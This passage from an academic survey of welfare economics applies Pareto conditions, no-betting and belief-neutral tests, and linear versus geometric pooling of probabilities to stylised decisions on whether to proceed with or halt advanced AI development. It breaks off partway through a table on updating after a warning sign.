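Rescaling is awkward because it depends on outcomes that neither option can produce. Suppose Ben considers some fate worse than catastrophe, at −16, and Ana does not. Neither proceeding nor stopping could lead to it. Ben's rescaled utility for stopping rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and his utility for catastrophe rises from 0 to 0.50. Stopping is now worth 1.75 in total and proceeding about 1.71, so the planner switches from proceeding to stopping because of something that cannot happen in either case. Brandl's result shows that anyone who objects has to reject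 one of the requirements. The natural one to reject is the requirement about options with equivalents, because without it the weights could vary with people's own preferences.

Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, also derive separate averages of beliefs and utilities, but from a "belief-proof" Pareto condition, which counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove that this condition is equivalent to such averaging, with no negative weights, both in Savage's framework and in one where options can include roulette-style lotteries.

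In their later work on deliberation, Billot and Qu require the planner to follow any preference that is unanimous when people keep their own values but adopt the group's shared belief, or when they keep their own beliefs but adopt the group's shared values. This condition holds exactly when the shared beliefs and values are weighted averages. Ana and Ben no longer agree once they adopt the estimate of about 26% that they reached through discussion. If the same weights (a third for Ana and two thirds for Ben) apply to their utilities, the shared risk tolerance is 22.5%. With that tolerance and their own estimates, Ana wants to proceed and Ben wants to stop. The condition therefore doesn't require the planner to follow their original agreement.

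The planner also doesn't have to settle on a single average. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), Alon and Gayer let her keep a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of the individuals'. She can then be unsure about the risk because people disagree, but she still accepts whatever they all believe.

### When agreement on a probability misleads

All these proposals require the planner to accept a probability that everyone shares. Mongin's urn example shows how this can lead to error, because both people gave an event a 10% probability when their two answers together proved it certain. Under the 2004 theorem, the planner's probability is a weighted average of theirs, so it must also be 10%, whatever weights she chooses.

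Mongin used the example against a principle about beliefs alone, which holds that if everyone considers one event more probable than another, the observer should too. He proved that his own repaired Pareto principle implies this one. If an outcome everybody prefers has utility 1 and its alternative has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet on an event equals the event's probability. People who agree on the outcomes and on which event is more probable will therefore prefer to bet on that event, and an observer who must follow their preference must also rank the events as they do. The urn example therefore counts against the repaired principle too, and Mongin takes it as a reason to question averaging.

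The difficulty can arise whenever people update on different private information, the observer sees their probabilities but not the information, and they do not tell each other their answers. Sharing answers once removes the problem in the urn example, but Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, there is some case where the remaining agreement still misleads. Unlimited exchange would prevent that. He relates this to Robert Aumann's proof that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities are common knowledge between them, those updated probabilities must be equal.

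Pivato and Tchouante apply the objection to the restricted Pareto condition. Their example is abstract, but its structure and numbers fit a story about AI. Two companies and a regulator are studying a model that has behaved strangely. There are four possible explanations, three harmless and one alarming. At first, the companies give the alarming one probabilities of 1/8 and 1/10, and the regulator gives it 1/6. Each then runs a private test that rules out two of the harmless explanations, and is left with a different harmless one from the others. With suitable starting probabilities for the harmless explanations, all three parties now give the alarming one a probability of 25%.

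They agree exactly, so the condition applies. Suppose one policy works well if the explanation is harmless and another works well if it is alarming. Both companies prefer the first, so the regulator has to endorse it. But any two of the tests together would rule out every harmless explanation, so if the companies and the regulator pooled their results, they would all prefer the second. They did not agree on the probability before the tests, so the condition began to apply only because they had learned different things.

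Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. Each person assigns probability 0 to whatever they have ruled out, so the planner can combine the exclusions. Pooling the information first and then looking for agreement would work in the example, but it requires the planner to know people's beliefs about every detail. A regulator who had asked only for the probability of the alarming explanation would have received three answers of 25% and seen no sign of a problem. Where AI companies keep their test results private, agreement on a probability is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

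### Treating values and forecasts as separate problems

Pivato and Tchouante argue that choosing a measure of social welfare is an ethical problem, that choosing society's beliefs is an epistemic one, and that no single theorem should be expected to solve both. They also say the best way to combine beliefs depends on the circumstances. Averaging is not always suitable because it hides private information and fits badly with the standard way of updating on evidence, which led Dietrich to geometric pooling. They therefore propose separate Pareto conditions for values and for beliefs, and a planner can accept either without the other.

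The condition for values uses what the economist Mark Machina called almost-objective uncertainty, an idea that goes back to Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people can agree on a roulette wheel's odds without understanding exactly how it works. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the share of today's office work that AI will do in 2040. Ana's probability density rises in a straight line from zero at a share of 0 to its peak at a share of 1, and Ben's is its mirror image. We can then ask whether a particular decimal digit of the share will be between 0 and 4.

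| Digit after the decimal point | Ana's probability that it is 0–4 | Ben's probability that it is 0–4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 75% |
| Second | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Third | 49.75% | 50.25% |

Their disagreement about the future of work hardly affects the later digits. Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of options whose outcomes depend on events like these, where people's probabilities get closer and closer. They require that if every individual eventually prefers one sequence to another, the planner does not eventually have the opposite preference. If all the individuals rank at least one pair of known-odds lotteries the same way, this condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs with no negative weights. The condition doesn't constrain her beliefs, because preferences over such sequences don't reveal what people believe about anything else.

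Private information can't lead people to a false agreement about whether a late digit is low or high. If Ana learned that the share would be above 70%, her probabilities for the first digit would change completely, but she would still consider a late digit about equally likely to be low or high.

The condition for beliefs applies only to options with two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If all the individuals prefer one of these options to another with the same two outcomes, the planner must too. When each person assigns a single probability to each event, the condition holds exactly when the planner's probability is a weighted average of theirs, with no negative weights. It does not constrain her utilities. The condition doesn't apply to Ana and Ben's choice, which has three outcomes (success, catastrophe and stopping). The urn example, where both people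 would rather bet on an odd number of white balls than an even one, is also an objection to it. It is more defensible to accept the condition for values and let the planner estimate the risk by other means. The drawback is that the Pareto principle then doesn't help her estimate that risk, on which the choice between proceeding and stopping depends.

Pivato and Tchouante also describe an approach Pivato published in 2022, in which people update on an endless stream of information. The planner has to respect only those unanimous preferences that persist in the long run. Again, her utility is a weighted sum and her beliefs are almost unrestricted. Ana and Ben's agreement might not last, because evidence could divide them just as discussion did.

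### Agreed probabilities about AI

The clearest cases in AI policy where everyone agrees on the probabilities are deliberate lotteries. A government could draw lots to decide which company receives scarce computing time, or which models an inspector examines. Everyone would know the odds, so the restricted Pareto condition would require the planner to follow a unanimous preference between two such lotteries. But these choices do not depend on how dangerous AI is.

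Second, if a model has answered millions of similar questions, people who see the same records will give nearly the same probability to an error on the next one. But the 2004 condition requires identical probabilities, so estimates of 1% and 1.1% do not make an agreed event. The measured frequencies also come from situations in which someone tested the model, while the disputes about catastrophe are largely about situations that nobody has tested. Pivato and Tchouante doubt that objective probabilities exist for unique future events such as a hypothetical war or financial crisis in 2060, and an AI catastrophe is an event of the same kind.

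People can still give the same doom estimate, as the two blocs did, but they may agree less than it appears. Suppose one researcher puts extinction at 10% because she fears losing control of AI systems, and another puts it at 10% because he fears an engineered pandemic. Each has studied one danger and gives the other no weight. If both are right about the danger they studied, and the two dangers are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The planner must still assign extinction a probability of 10%, because it is a single outcome and both researchers give it that probability. This is the same problem as in the urn example, with a more likely cause.

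The restricted Pareto condition therefore affects the most important decision only through the averaging it implies. Deriving that averaging relies on people's preferences between bets on whether AI development would end in catastrophe, and these bets have the same flaw as insurance against extinction. But Savage's theory allows such imaginary bets, so anyone who uses it to define Ana's 1% can hardly object to them here.

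A stronger objection is that when people's utilities vary with the state of the world, their choices don't reveal a definite probability for the planner to average. In a 2022 draft of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante report that Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject averaging beliefs and utilities separately, partly for this reason. Sprumont instead keeps the full ex ante Pareto principle and works only with people's overall preferences, but society's decisions are then no longer consistent with maximising expected utility.

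## Tests that ask whether one shared belief could justify the choice

The restricted Pareto condition commits a planner to averaging people's beliefs. Economists have also proposed less ambitious tests, in which the planner takes a choice that people already favour and checks whether their agreement depends on incompatible beliefs. She doesn't need a probability of her own for these tests, but they leave many pairs of options unranked.

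### No-betting Pareto

Gilboa and Schmeidler returned to the problem with the economist Larry Samuelson in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), which starts from two trades with the same mathematics. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple as much as two bananas, and the other values a banana as much as two apples. They swap, and each ends up with two of the fruit they prefer.

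In the other trade, two people have a dollar each and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. The first gives this a probability of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. They agree that the first will get both dollars if oil is above $100 and the second will get both if it isn't. Each expects to end up with $2 × 2/3 ≈ $1.33 instead of $1.

In the fruit trade, x₁ and x₂ are a person's apples and bananas. In the oil bet, they are her dollars if the oil price is high and her dollars if it is low. In both, one person maximises 2x₁ + x₂ and the other maximises x₁ + 2x₂. But the fruit trade leaves both people better off, since neither taste is a mistake, whereas the oil bet only moves a dollar from whoever turns out to be wrong to the other person.

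To separate the two cases, Gilboa and colleagues say that one option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

1. Everyone whom the choice affects strictly prefers the option, judged by their own beliefs.
2. There is at least one probability distribution p₀ under which all of them would still strictly prefer it.

For options f and g, the second condition requires a single belief p₀, a probability distribution over the states s, such that Σ p₀(s)uᵢ(f(s)) > Σ p₀(s)uᵢ(g(s)) for every affected person i. A person is affected if, in at least one state, she prefers one option's outcome to the other's. Nobody has to hold p₀, and it can lie outside the range of people's actual beliefs.

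The oil bet fails because one person expects to gain only if the probability of a high price is above 1/2, and the other only if it is below 1/2. A start-up can pass despite a larger disagreement. An entrepreneur gives her company a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million on it. An investor who puts the chance at only 30% supplies the money in return for half the profit. He gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so he expects to gain $0.65 million and would invest at any probability above about 18%. The entrepreneur can gain $4.5 million and risks none of her own money. Both would therefore accept the deal if they shared any probability from 30% to 90%.

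Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when every weighted average of the affected people's gains and losses is positive in at least one state, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. One direction is easy to prove. If everyone gains in expectation under some shared belief, then any weighted average of their gains and losses also has a positive expected value, so it must be positive in some state.

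The other half uses a game in which one player picks a state, an opponent picks one of the affected people, and the player scores whatever that person gains from the new option in that state. Picking the state at random with probabilities p₀ gives the player a positive expected score against every choice of person if and only if everyone's expected gain under p₀ is positive. By the minimax theorem, such probabilities exist if, for each way the opponent might randomise over people, the player can reply with a state that gives her a positive expected score. That score is a weighted average of people's gains in the state, with the opponent's probabilities as the weights.

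In the oil bet, the equal-weight average gain is zero in either state, because one person wins what the other loses. In the start-up, the average gain is positive if the company succeeds, whatever the weights.

For trades involving only money, Gilboa and colleagues also describe the agreements that fail as those that would let a bookmaker design a bet that at least two of the parties would accept even if they started with no risk. The bookmaker would need to know the parties' utilities and that they had agreed, but not their probabilities.

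### Applying the test to the two AI gambles

Let a, c and d be shared probabilities that bloc A wins the race, that bloc B wins it and that it ends in catastrophe. For both blocs to prefer racing to a joint halt, we need

a − 2c − 5d > 0 for bloc A, and

c − 2a − 5d > 0 for bloc B.

Adding the two inequalities gives −a − c − 10d > 0, which is impossible because probabilities can't be negative, so the race fails the test. The theorem gives the same answer more quickly. With equal weights, the two blocs' average payoff is −0.5 if either wins and −5 after a catastrophe, so racing never raises the average.

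Ana and Ben's agreement to proceed passes, because both would proceed at Ana's 1%, or at any other shared estimate below 5%. No common-stakes gamble in which everyone gains from success can fail the second condition, because a shared belief that success is certain would make everyone want to proceed. Suppose one person puts catastrophe at 96% and accepts anything up to 97%, as Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation would allow, while another puts it at 0.5% and accepts up to 1%. Their agreement to proceed would also pass. For gambles of this kind, no-betting Pareto is the same as the ex ante Pareto principle.

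Gilboa and colleagues designed the test for voluntary trades, not for decisions a country has to make for everyone at once, such as whether to use nuclear power or go to war. They associate averaging beliefs and utilities with those national decisions and find it less relevant to voluntary trades. Whether to proceed with advanced AI is much more like the decision about nuclear power. The race is more like a trade, since it involves two parties who each believe they are getting the better of the other.

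Failing the test also doesn't show that the alternative is better. The planner loses one argument for racing, but a halt can't meet the first condition because both blocs prefer racing, so the test gives her no ranking of the two.

### The list of possible outcomes

The result can depend on whether the planner includes outcomes that everyone considers impossible. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which two investors are each certain of a different state. Each would gain in the state he expects and lose in the one his partner expects. Both would gain in a third state, to which they both give probability 0. Their joint investment passes the test because both would favour it if they considered all three states equally likely.

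Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that at least one investor must be wrong, so an observer should hesitate to accept even what the investors agree on. But they admit that the same reasoning creates a problem, because adding a state in which an option brings everyone "eternal bliss" will make the option pass the test, however unlikely everyone thinks that state is.

Such a state is easy to imagine for AI. Suppose someone adds a fourth possible result of the race, in which the winner shares its technology and both blocs are better off than under a halt. Both governments consider this result impossible, so they still value racing at 0.1. Racing now passes the test, because both would gain from it if they were sure of the fourth result.

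Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, closes this loophole by requiring the shared belief to keep any probability that people already agree on. His example is a bet on what is inside a pillow. Both bettors think there is a 10% chance that the pillow is a valuable limited edition, in which case they would sell it and share the profit. They disagree about the other possible fillings. A shared belief that the pillow is 70% likely to be the limited edition would make both want the bet, but Qu rules that belief out because both put the chance at 10%. In the race, the shared belief must give catastrophe 10% and the generous winner 0%, so racing fails again. Qu's requirement changes nothing for Ana and Ben, because they disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

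Qu's reason is that only conflicting beliefs justify a planner's interference, so the planner has no grounds to interfere where people agree. This is a sensible limit, but the planner should not treat the agreed figure as reliable, for the reasons shown by Mongin's urn and the three private tests of the AI model.

Adding detail can also turn a pass into a fail. In the earlier extension of Ana and Ben's case, success led to public or private control of the technology, and either kind left the two of them together 3 units worse off than stopping. The equal-weight average is then −1.5 under either kind of control and −12.5 after a catastrophe, so no shared belief could make both of them proceed. Their agreement now fails the test, though it passes when success is treated as a single outcome. A planner who applies the test to AI therefore has to know what each person expects success to bring,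 although part of the test's appeal was that she wouldn't have to ask about beliefs.

The test can also be inconsistent across a series of choices. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, prove that option A can pass the test against B, and B against C, while A fails against C. A hypothetical option, building the AI together, shows how this could happen to the blocs. Each bloc values the joint project at 0.7 if it goes well and −6 if it ends in catastrophe, compared with −5 for a catastrophe in the race. With a 10% risk, the joint project is worth 0.63 − 0.6 = 0.03 to each.

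Both blocs prefer the joint project to a halt, and this preference passes the test as a common-stakes gamble. Both also prefer racing, at 0.1, to the joint project. That preference passes too, because both would choose the race if they were certain of catastrophe, since catastrophe is less bad there. A planner who approved one step at a time would therefore move from the halt to the race, although the race fails the test when she compares it directly with the halt. Gayer and colleagues show that a sequence of approved steps can't lead to a bet if each step only redistributes a fixed amount of wealth in every state, but AI development changes how much there is to share.

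### Testing every belief that people hold

Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, unanimity Pareto, which requires everyone to prefer the option under each person's beliefs. Levi proposed the same re-evaluation in 1990. Gayer and colleagues explain it as a matter of good faith. They imagine a woman who asks her father about a stock market bet similar to the one on oil. He tells her that if her own forecast is right, she should be warning the other party to stay away.

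Their example of an agreement that passes no-betting Pareto and can fail unanimity Pareto is another start-up. Ada, the founder, is 90% sure it will succeed. She has no money to lose but will have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Babbage puts the chance at 30% and is happy to invest at those odds, but he thinks Ada is making a mistake and would tell her so if she were his daughter. Ben is in Babbage's position. He wants to proceed, but he would want to stop if he had Ana's values. Ana and Ben's agreement therefore fails this test, as it failed Levi's. The race also fails this test, because each bloc would value it at −2 under the other's forecast.

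*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with another bet about a pillow, this one between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that the pillow contained natural down, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They agreed to cut it open, with the loser paying the winner $100 and the winner buying a new pillow for $50. Each expected to gain $35. But whoever was right, the $100 would only pass from one to the other, and together they would lose the $50 spent on replacing the pillow.

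Brunnermeier and colleagues suppose that the planner is sure some people's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, but doesn't know whose. She sets welfare weights, adds up everyone's expected utility under one common belief, and repeats the calculation for every mixture of the beliefs people hold. An option is belief-neutral superior to another if it does at least as well under every mixture and better under at least one. The comparison doesn't depend on which option people prefer under their own beliefs.

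Every mixture of the two blocs' beliefs gives catastrophe a 10% probability and divides the other 90% between the two victories. With equal weights, racing has a total value of −0.9 − 1.0 = −1.9 however the 90% is divided, against 0 for a halt. The halt is therefore superior unless one bloc has more than 20 times the other's weight, so here the planner does gain an argument for it.

Mixtures of Ana's and Ben's probabilities range from 1% to 38%. With equal weights, proceeding is better below about 17% and stopping above it, so neither option is superior. Stopping can't be superior under any weights, because Ana and Ben would both gain from proceeding if the probability were 1%. Proceeding is superior only if Ben has more than 33 times Ana's weight.

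Brunnermeier and colleagues expect that their test will sometimes yield no ranking. If Wilson had thought the pillow was poisonous, and removing it had been worth $100, the bet would have been worthwhile on his belief but wasteful on Stiglitz's. In such cases they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. That advice suits ordinary markets, where intervening without a clear reason is likely to do harm. In Ana and Ben's case, it would let development go ahead by default, although the planner has found no more support for proceeding than for stopping.

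These tests also let the planner narrow the set of reasonable beliefs if she has grounds to, so research could settle a choice that the tests alone cannot. If research ruled out any risk above 15%, proceeding would be superior for Ana and Ben, and if it ruled out any risk below 20%, stopping would be.

Another version of the criterion uses no welfare weights. An option is belief-neutral efficient if, under every mixture, no available alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Without compensation between people, this version always accepts a unanimous decision to proceed with a common-stakes gamble. The person with the highest estimate, here Ben, wants to proceed at that estimate and therefore at any lower one, so stopping would always make him worse off. If Ana could compensate him one for one for stopping, the planner again could not reach a verdict, because at probabilities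 above about 17% Ana would gain more from stopping than Ben would lose.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) applies a similar idea to the choice of a voting rule. Suppose a group will decide on an amendment, and supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of the members agree with them. Everyone may then welcome a two-thirds rule, because each side expects to win. The paper instead tests whether, under every distribution of opinion the planner considers possible, a rule would give at least one member a better than even chance of getting their way. A two-thirds rule can fail this test. If five of nine members, chosen at random each time, support each proposal, the group rejects every proposal and each member gets their way only four times in nine. An international body that voted on whether to pause AI development could have the same problem.

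### Agreement about tastes

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon, whose 2016 work let people hold ranges of probabilities, also proposed a condition that is nearly the reverse of the restricted Pareto condition. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, call it common-taste Pareto. It requires the planner to follow a unanimous preference between two options when people have the same tastes, even if their beliefs differ. People have the same tastes if they rank all the possible outcomes, and all lotteries over those outcomes, in the same order.

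The clause about lotteries matters for AI. Ana and Ben both rank success above stopping and stopping above catastrophe, but they don't have common tastes over lotteries. Ana values a lottery with a known 80% chance of success and 20% chance of catastrophe at −3, while Ben values it at +2, so only Ben would choose it over stopping. In a choice between proceeding and stopping, people who rank the three outcomes in this order have common tastes in this sense only if they have the same risk tolerance. If Ana and Ben both tolerated up to a 40% risk of catastrophe, the planner would have to proceed with them, and any average of their estimates would justify her choice. Their tolerances differ, so the condition doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to the blocs either, because each wants a different winner.

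Danan and colleagues proved that if everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, the condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights, and each of her probabilities is a weighted average of theirs. Kurata and Nakamura show that a planner who must follow every preference that survives a full exchange of beliefs faces the same constraint. So a planner who accepts only very secure agreements, those that pass unanimity Pareto, must still average people's probabilities.

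| Test | What it requires | Ana and Ben proceed | The two blocs race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-betting Pareto | Everyone prefers the option, and would under some shared belief | Passes at any shared estimate below 5% | Fails, and the planner has no ranking |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | The same, but the shared belief must match agreed probabilities | Passes | Fails, even with an added outcome that both think impossible |
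| Belief-neutral comparison (equal weights) | A higher total under every mixture of people's beliefs | No verdict: proceeding is better below about 17%, stopping above | A halt is better under every mixture |
| Unanimity Pareto | Everyone prefers the option under each person's beliefs | Fails: Ana is at −6.60 at Ben's estimate | Fails: each bloc is at −2 under the other's forecast |
| Common-taste Pareto | Everyone prefers the option and has the same tastes, including for lotteries | Does not apply, since their risk tolerances differ | Does not apply, since each wants to win |

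These results treat success as a single outcome.

### People who share a range of beliefs

All these tests treat disagreement between people's beliefs as the source of spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura show that it can also arise when people hold identical beliefs, if those beliefs are ranges of probabilities. In their model, a person judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability she finds plausible. Otherwise she reserves judgement.

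Abstentions of this kind are informative, because a person who won't say that a policy is at least as good as its alternative must have some reason. Kurata and Nakamura therefore consider a counterpart of the Pareto principle, under which the planner should not judge X at least as good as Y if no individual does.

Their example has two politicians considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both consider any probability between 20% and 80% plausible for the first state. The reform is worth 24 − 14 = +10 to the first politician if that probability is 80%, and the same to the second if it is 20%, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the new principle, the planner can't say so either. But the two politicians' payoffs from the reform add up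 to −40 in both states, so a planner who weights them equally should prefer the status quo whatever probabilities she assigns to the states.

The two blocs could reach the same position after sharing all their intelligence. Suppose both governments accept that bloc A's chance of winning is somewhere between 10% and 80%, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Bloc A can point to the top of the range, where racing is worth +0.1 to it, and bloc B can point to the bottom. Neither will say that a halt is at least as good as racing, although they no longer disagree about the facts and the race has a total value of −1.9 throughout the range.

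Kurata and Nakamura's impossibility theorem assumes, like Mongin's, that each person has a pair of outcomes that only they care about. A planner who follows the new principle can then give weight to more than one person only if those people all hold the same single probability; sharing a range of probabilities is not enough. This condition is stricter than the one in Danan and colleagues' theorem on the ordinary Pareto principle, which requires only that people's ranges overlap.

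The impossibility disappears if the new principle covers only options on which people have common tastes. The planner's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and whichever probability is picked from each person's range, her own range must include some weighted average of the picks. If Ana considers 0.5% to 3% plausible and Ben 20% to 38%, the planner's range can be a single number anywhere from 3% to 20%. If their ranges are 1% to 10% and 5% to 38%, her range must include every figure from 5% to 10%, because both Ana and Ben find those plausible. The original common-taste condition would have let her leave those figures out.

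### Passing on the most optimistic belief

Ana and Ben's agreement passes no-betting Pareto only because the planner may evaluate it at an estimate below 5%, even though one of them thinks the risk is 38%. Whether this is a defect depends on what the planner uses the test for.

Gilboa and colleagues defend the permissive version as a minimal change to a principle that most economists accept. They want to reject a unanimous preference only when the case against it is compelling, and they think it is compelling when no single belief could justify the choice for everyone. They also favor the test because a regulator can apply it without knowing people's beliefs. In their example, a pension fund and an investment bank that want to trade would have to produce one forecast under which both gain. The stricter tests require the regulator to find out what each party really believes, and the parties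 may have reason to mislead her. Although Gayer and colleagues set out unanimity Pareto, they concentrate on the permissive test for the same reasons when they discuss practical application.

Others think even the permissive test interferes too much. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* lists three conditions for a regulator who judges trades by the parties' beliefs. She should not object to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If she accepts several unrelated trades of this kind, she should accept them together. And if she accepts two unrelated trades together, she should accept each one alone. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to never object to any trade.

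No-betting Pareto violates the condition that if two unrelated trades are each acceptable, they are acceptable together. Suppose one group, who all put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, invest in a project that is worthwhile only if the risk is below 5%. Another group, who all put the risk at 38%, build shelters that are worthwhile only if it is above 20%. Each agreement passes the test alone, but no shared belief justifies both. This is a problem for a financial regulator, who has to decide which trades to examine together. It matters less for a decision to proceed with AI, which affects everyone and can't be split into unrelated parts.

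The minimal approach is reasonable for the start-up. If Ada's 90% is wrong, she loses three years, and she chose to take that risk. The approach also fits its name when it lets Ana and Ben through, because they are not betting against each other. Neither expects to profit from the other's mistake, and a catastrophe would be bad for both. A planner who wants only to stop governments or companies from gambling at each other's expense can use the test on the race and has no reason to object to that result.

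The existence of a shared belief that favours proceeding is a poor reason for the planner to proceed, though, because another shared belief favours stopping. If Ana and Ben shared an estimate below 5%, both would want to go ahead, and if they shared one above 40%, both would want to stop. Gilboa and colleagues can't dismiss the higher figure on the ground that neither person believes it, since they allow beliefs that nobody holds and argue that people who disagree may all be wrong. Only the first condition, that Ana and Ben both want to proceed, favours proceeding over stopping, and Mongin objected that this agreement carries no weight when their reasons conflict. To decide between an estimate below 5% and one above 40%, the planner needs evidence about the risk or some way of combining the estimates she has.

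## Averaging doom estimates and values separately

Howard Raiffa advised anyone facing a divided panel of experts to average their probabilities, average their utilities, and use the two averages to choose. When the choice is between proceeding and stopping, this means comparing two percentages.

### The pooled decision rule

Suppose person i has a doom estimate pᵢ, gains bᵢ from success and loses Lᵢ in a catastrophe. Her stake is then bᵢ + Lᵢ. The planner combines everyone's estimates into a single estimate P and adds up everyone's utilities. Proceeding is then worth

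Σ[(1 − P)bᵢ − PLᵢ] = Σbᵢ − P × Σ(bᵢ + Lᵢ)

and stopping is worth 0, so the planner should

proceed exactly when P < T, where T = Σbᵢ / Σ(bᵢ + Lᵢ).

This is the individual rule, p < t, with totals in place of one person's b and L. Because bᵢ equals tᵢ times person i's stake, T is the average of people's risk tolerances, each weighted by that person's share of the total stake.

Ana's stake is 20 and Ben's is 10, so the pooled tolerance is two thirds of Ana's 5% plus one third of Ben's 40%, or 16.7%. The plain average of their estimates, 1% and 38%, is 19.5%. This exceeds the pooled tolerance, so the planner stops, although Ana and Ben would both proceed. The planner values proceeding at 5 − 30 × 0.195 = −0.85.

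In the two blocs' race, a victory by either bloc leaves the pair 1 unit worse off than a halt would, and a catastrophe leaves them 10 units worse off. With equal weights, the planner's pooled tolerance is therefore −1/9. No probability of catastrophe can be that low, so she chooses a halt whatever she believes about the risk.

### How little it takes to reverse the verdict

Ana's and Ben's choices don't reveal that her stake is twice his, so the planner needs some other basis for comparing their stakes, and her decision depends on which one she uses. Under Brandl's rule, which makes the stakes equal, the pooled tolerance was 22.5% and the planner proceeded. She would also proceed on any scale that makes Ben's stake more than about 71% of Ana's.

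The weights on beliefs matter as much. With stakes of 20 and 10, the planner stops if Ben's estimate gets more than 42% of the weight, and with equal stakes the threshold is 58%. If the weight is between those figures, her decision depends on how she compares Ana's stake with Ben's.

For common-stakes gambles, there is one way to guarantee that the planner never overturns a unanimous choice. Let σᵢ be a person's share of the total stake and vᵢ the weight on her estimate. If the planner sets every vᵢ equal to σᵢ, then

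P − T = Σσᵢpᵢ − Σσᵢtᵢ = Σσᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ).

If everyone wants to proceed, every pᵢ − tᵢ is negative, so the sum is negative and the planner proceeds. If everyone wants to stop, every term is positive and she stops.

Equal stakes with equal belief weights meet this condition, which is why the rescaled version agrees with Ana and Ben. The original version fails it because Ben has a third of the stake but half the belief weight. Weighting the estimates by stake would give 13.3%, 3.3 percentage points below the pooled tolerance. Ben's extra sixth of the belief weight adds 37/6, or about 6.2 points, which reverses the choice.

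Whenever the two sets of weights differ, the planner would overturn some unanimous choice. At least one person's share of the belief weight then exceeds her share of the stake, and the reverse is true of at least one other. If the first has a high tolerance, the second has a low one, and everyone's estimate is just below their own tolerance, the planner's estimate will be above the pooled tolerance.

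A planner who weights estimates by expertise must therefore be prepared to overrule everybody. If she thinks Ben knows far more about AI and gives his estimate 80% of the weight, the weighted average is 30.6%, which is too high on either scale. Overruling both of them is reasonable, since if Ben is the better forecaster, Ana supports proceeding only because she has underestimated the risk.

The planner must also decide which probabilities to average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) splits the risk into steps that include a takeover by advanced AI and a conflict between the AI's goals and human flourishing. Suppose one person puts a takeover at 90% and conflicting goals, given a takeover, at 10%, and another reverses the two figures. Both put catastrophe at 9%. If the planner averages each step and then multiplies, she gets 50% × 50% = 25%, nearly three times the risk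 either person sees. She should instead average the final figures, or the probabilities of complete sequences of events.

### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

A weighted average of probabilities is called linear pooling. The main alternative, geometric pooling, takes a weighted geometric mean of people's odds. Ana's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and Ben's are 38 to 62, or 0.613. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 0.0101 × 0.613, or 0.0787, which corresponds to a probability of 7.3%. This is well below the pooled tolerance on either scale.

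| How the planner combines the estimates | Pooled estimate | Stakes of 20 and 10 (tolerance 16.7%) | Equal stakes (tolerance 22.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 19.5% | Stop | Proceed |
| Linear, two thirds on Ana | 13.3% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Linear, 80% on Ben | 30.6% | Stop | Stop |
| Geometric, equal weights | 7.3% | Proceed | Proceed |

Geometric pooling is sensitive to ratios, so very small estimates can pull the result down sharply. If Ana put the risk at one in a million instead of 1%, the linear average would barely move, from 19.5% to 19.0%, but the geometric average would fall from 7.3% to 0.08%. If she put it at exactly zero, the geometric average would be zero whatever Ben thought. Linear pooling has the opposite weakness, because with equal weights Ben's 38% keeps the average at 19% or more, however good Ana's reasons for dismissing the risk.

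Geometric pooling also depends on how finely the planner divides the possible outcomes. In the earlier extension of the example, success led to public or private control of the technology, and Ana put public control at 90% while Ben put it at 10%. If the planner pools the probabilities of catastrophe, success under public control and success under private control, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, the planner's estimate of catastrophe rises from 7.3% to 11.6%. If Ana and Ben put public control at 99% and 1%, it would be 28%. Neither has changed their mind about catastrophe, but their disagreement about control shrinks the pooled probability of each kind of success, so rescaling raises the probability of catastrophe. A linear average stays at 19.5% throughout.

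The problem is clearer with the two blocs. Both put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, but pooling their forecasts geometrically over the three outcomes of the race gives 15%. The verdict on racing doesn't change, because its total value is negative in every outcome, but a planner would struggle to explain to the two governments why the 10% they agreed on was too low.

### New evidence

The best argument for geometric pooling concerns what happens when people get new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears, and Ana and Ben agree that it is five times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by five. Ana's estimate rises to 4.8%, just within her tolerance of 5%, and Ben's rises to 75.4%, so he now wants to stop.

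The planner can let people update their estimates and then pool the results, or she can pool their estimates first and then update the pooled estimate. Under linear pooling, the two procedures give different answers.

| Strength of the warning | Ana | Ben | Linear, people update first | Linear, the planner updates her pooled estimate | Geometric, either order |
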